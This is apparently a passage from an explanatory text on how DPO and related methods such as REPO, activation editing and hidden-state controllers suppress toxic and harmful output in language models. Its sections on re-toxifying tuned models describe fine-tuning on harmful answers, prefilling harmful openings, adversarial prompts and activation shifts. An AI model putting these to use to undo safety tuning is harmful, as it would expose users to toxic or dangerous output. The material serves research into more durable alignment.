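In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the reduction comes from the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on Lee and colleagues' pairs, then used activation patching, which replaces the activations of chosen neurons in one model with their values from another. They ran the original model with the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe set to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this patch should have achieved most of its effect.

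It achieved very little in two of the four models. The table shows average toxicity on the challenge prompts, scored with Detoxify.

| Change to the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction achieved by that patch | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
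| Four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons mattered most in GPT-2, the only model Lee and colleagues had studied, but even there they accounted for only about a quarter of the reduction. An earlier abstract, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, had put their share at 31.8% using a different method, which added up each neuron's contribution in the direction of the probe.

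Yang and colleagues traced the rest to small shifts in activation across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity depends on its activation and the direction of its value vector, so there are four ways to lower it. The activations in the table below are invented, and each value vector's alignment with the toxicity probe is 0.5 or −0.5, but the last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons whose contributions fell.

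| Value vector | Activation | Contribution to toxicity | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | 0.40 → 0.42 | −0.20 → −0.21 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the neurons in the first row. In the last two rows, DPO strengthens signals that lead away from toxic words. Each of these changes is tiny, but the contributions of about 240,000 neurons fell in Llama.

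Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. This is weaker support than it seems, because the groups cover every possible combination of signs and Yang and colleagues included only neurons whose contributions to toxicity had fallen. Patching only those neurons was therefore very likely to reduce toxicity.

Between 42% and 48% of each model's neurons contributed more to toxicity after DPO, and patching only these neurons made all four models more toxic. How much a neuron shifted was essentially uncorrelated with how closely its value vector matched the probe. DPO seems to reduce toxicity because its helpful changes modestly outweigh its harmful ones, rather than because the changes are targeted.

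These findings depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, roughly matching strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of neurons pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), which uses probes to choose the preferred answer in each DPO pair, also found that probes trained on different toxic comments pointed in quite different directions. Whether a neuron counts as toxic therefore depends partly on the probe.

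### Reducing toxicity by editing activations

If DPO works through many small shifts, a developer should be able to get a similar effect by making them directly. Yang and colleagues tried this without training on preference pairs or using information from the tuned models. They selected 55% of the neurons (about 250,000 in Llama) and changed each activation by 1%, lowering it if the neuron's value vector pointed towards toxicity and raising it if the vector pointed away.

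| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after editing | F1 before | F1 after DPO | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Editing reduced toxicity more than DPO in three models and equally in Llama. But F1, which measures word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, was 6% to 11% lower after editing than after DPO. Editing more neurons lowered both toxicity and F1 further. At 80%, Llama's toxicity fell to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186.

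Editing did less damage than DPO as measured by perplexity. DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 7.0 to 14.7, while editing raised it only to 7.1. The two measures therefore rank the methods differently on damage to ordinary writing, and neither tests whether the model can still hold a useful conversation.

These results are the best evidence for Yang and colleagues' account, because the researchers chose the neurons without looking at what DPO had done. The results do not prove that DPO works the same way, because different changes can have the same effect. For example, subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction. That is consistent with *MetaSteer* (2026), which approximates DPO as adding one fixed vector to the internal state.

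Editing still needs a probe trained on labelled examples. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with the difference between the average vectors of five swear words and of five friendly words such as "thanks" and "welcome". At the 55% setting, this version did worse than DPO in three models, with Gemma's scores almost equal. A shop could use either version only if it ran the model itself, because hosted services do not normally let customers change activations.

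### Why English training works in other languages

To find out why DPO on English pairs made models less toxic in 17 languages, Li and colleagues examined mGPT, the multilingual model with the largest reduction in toxicity. They trained a probe on English comments and took the 100 neurons whose value vectors matched it best. Of these, 36 had positive average activations when the model continued toxic English prompts.

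The 36 neurons were multilingual. One promoted sexual terms in English, German, Russian and other languages, and another promoted words for propaganda and corruption in several languages. Toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages activated the neurons. After DPO on English pairs, their activations fell in every language tested.

Li and colleagues then changed these activations directly. Lowering them in all 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000 in the model, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising them in just four neurons that promoted sexual terms made the model complete "I want to" obscenely in Chinese, French and Spanish.

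Li and colleagues attribute the transfer between languages to the suppression of these shared neurons. They showed that suppressing the neurons is enough to reduce toxicity, but they did not set the neurons to the activation levels that DPO produced. Doing so could reduce toxicity much less, as it did in Yang and colleagues' models.

A broader explanation fits both studies. If a model represents an insult in Spanish much as it represents the same insult in English, then any change that moves the model away from one should also move it away from the other, however many neurons are involved. This would also explain why toxicity tended to fall further in languages whose sentences mGPT matched better to English (a correlation of 0.73). The neuron analysis covers only mGPT, so the explanation is less certain for larger models.

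### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

If the means of writing toxic text remain in the model, light further training can bring the behaviour back. Sepahvand and colleagues designed a form of preference tuning, called representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO), to make this harder. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but has two different objectives:

- On the harmless continuation, the model should keep assigning the same probabilities to each next token as the reference model does. A KL penalty enforces this.
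- On the toxic continuation, the model's internal states should become indistinguishable from those for the harmless one. A small extra network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the state at each token which continuation it came from. Training adjusts the language model to make those predictions fail.

With a weight α between 0 and 1, the language model minimises:

loss = α × KL penalty − (1 − α) × discriminator's loss

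The minus sign rewards the language model when the discriminator does badly. Since the discriminator is learning at the same time, the model can at best reduce its accuracy to chance, which gives a loss of 0.693 per token. The discriminator takes its input from the final layer, which the model uses to calculate the next token's probabilities. If the states there after the start of an insult match those for harmless text, the model should continue as it would from harmless text.

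On toxic examples from the pair dataset, REPO reduced GPT-2 small's toxicity from about 0.28 to 0.096, while DPO reduced it to 0.151. A later table in the same paper gives 0.102 for REPO, still below DPO's score. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text and Gemma 2B's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to make two tuned models toxic again. They trained each model briefly on toxic or harmless continuations, searched for adversarial prompts, and removed the average shift that tuning had made to the model's internal states. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

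| Condition | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After tuning | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
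| Tuning's average shift removed | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO ended with lower toxicity than DPO in every test. Its clearest advantage was on GPT-2 against adversarial prompts, which made the DPO model more toxic than the original model was on ordinary test prompts. The search for these prompts used the original model's internal states, so an ordinary customer could not run it.

DPO's effects also lasted better than the paper's description of DPO as "easily undone" suggests. Brief training on toxic text restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 and 25% of what it had removed from Gemma, compared with 29% and 15% for REPO. When the researchers removed the average shift that tuning had caused in GPT-2, toxicity rose slightly more with REPO than with DPO.

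The models in these experiments had at most about 2 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models so that they could study every layer. They say that REPO should work on larger models but have not shown this. They relied on the Perspective API for all toxicity scores.

### The first few tokens of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the versions from before safety tuning. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned and untuned models continued it in similar ways.

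The tuned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to these requests. That opening alone prevents most harmful answers, even without tuning. When Qi and colleagues made the untuned models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Conversely, when a tuned model's reply began with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

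Further training mostly affects the same few tokens. After a few steps of training on harmful answers, the tuned Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the start of the reply.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data cause this. People writing example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has a harmful continuation to penalise.

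DPO's pairs contain full harmful answers, but the later tokens may have little influence on training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on how much these tokens contribute to DPO's updates, and finds that the contribution stays small throughout training. One reason is that a reply's opening makes the rest predictable. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so it is 50 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal in SFT, RLHF and DPO because they affect the predictions of all later tokens.

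Training can also affect later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept DPO's loss but presented the preference pairs in order of difficulty and updated the reference model between three stages. They report that this extended DPO's effect beyond the first few tokens. Averaged over three models, it reduced harmful replies on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five attacks by 16.5 points, with almost no over-refusal.

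Kumar and colleagues also had an AI judge check PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the SafeDPO and Suan experiments described earlier, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. In many pairs, the preferred answer was only the less harmful of two harmful ones, so training that fails to last may sometimes have steered the model toward unsafe answers from the start.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can verify. The trained models' KL divergence from the original models stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Training therefore changes the whole response to a safety prompt, though not every change is necessarily an improvement.

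These studies concern refusals, and insults may follow a different pattern because they can appear anywhere in a reply, whereas a refusal is clear from the first words. Still, the shop's assistant could have a similar weakness if its tuning mostly affected how replies begin. It might approve a refund it should refuse once it has written "Of course!" The shop could add pairs in which both replies start that way, but the preferred one continues, "Let me check the date first. I'm afraid returns closed last week." Nobody appears to have tested this for brand safety.

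### Opposing signals that remain after DPO

Recent work on a model's hidden, or internal, states gives more evidence that tuning leaves unwanted tendencies in place. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured these tendencies by switching off one part of a model at a time. A part had been supporting the preferred answer if switching it off weakened the model's preference for that answer, and opposing it if the preference grew stronger.

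They applied this to the 32 attention layers of Llama 3 8B. The model had to answer questions from a supplied text that contradicted what it had learned before. For 283 of 300 questions, some layers clearly supported the preferred answer while others clearly opposed it. DPO changed the layers' effects substantially, and on average eight layers switched between supporting and opposing the preferred answer. But 11 of the 32 still opposed it after tuning. The model answered better because the balance between supporting and opposing effects had changed, much as Yang and colleagues found for toxicity.

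Zhang and colleagues also trained small controllers, with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, that adjust the model's internal states at a few selected places and leave its weights unchanged. One version acts on every token and the other only on the prompt. The table compares the controllers with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, where an AI judge chose between each model's summary and one written by a person.

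| Method | Win rate, GPT-J 6B (%) | Win rate, Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 62.1 | 84.7 |
| Controller, every token | 61.7 | 79.1 |
| Controller, prompt only | 52.8 | 82.8 |

That is close to DPO for so few parameters, though the DPO models already existed and had different training data and computing budgets. Results on the factual questions were less consistent. With Llama, the controller that acted on every token never matched the expected wording exactly, compared with 44% of the time for DPO and 65% for the prompt-only version. The study did not test toxicity.

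A controller is easy to switch on and off, which would suit a company that wants to use one model for several brand voices. It also makes the suppression explicit, since removing the controller restores the original model exactly.

### Suppressed or removed?

The evidence suggests that DPO suppresses toxic behaviour rather than removing it. Toxic neurons keep their value vectors, many other neurons contribute more to toxicity after tuning, and brief further training brings back some of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as thinly masked and say that small disruptions anywhere in the network might expose them, although they did not test random disruptions.

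If a model quickly becomes toxic again after further training, it may have kept the ability to write toxic text, or that ability may be easy to learn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same training to a similar model that had never learned to write toxic text. Sepahvand and colleagues did not make that comparison.

Saying that REPO removes toxicity would also be an overstatement. It changed the weights more than DPO did, but it barely changed the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons. It had a larger effect on how strongly those neurons activated. With a simpler discriminator, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 0.240 instead of 0.191. Even if one small network cannot distinguish the internal states, a more powerful network, or one reading an earlier layer, might still find a difference.

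Complete removal might not be desirable, because an assistant has to recognise an insult to respond to it calmly, and a model with no internal trace of toxicity might be unable to. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a system could also check for this recognition to stop a harmful reply after its opening words. It inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply, and read the model's internal state there. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer as the reply went on, even though the model was still writing it.

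How long suppression lasts also depends on who can change the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so its developer cannot count on suppression lasting. Customers of a shop that uses a hosted model can only send it messages, so the shop's own next update is more likely to weaken the suppression. In Sepahvand and colleagues' tests, training the DPO version of Gemma on harmless text raised its toxicity from 0.244 to 0.304, exactly as much as training it on toxic text. The advice to retest after every change therefore applies even when a shop only trains its assistant on new product descriptions.
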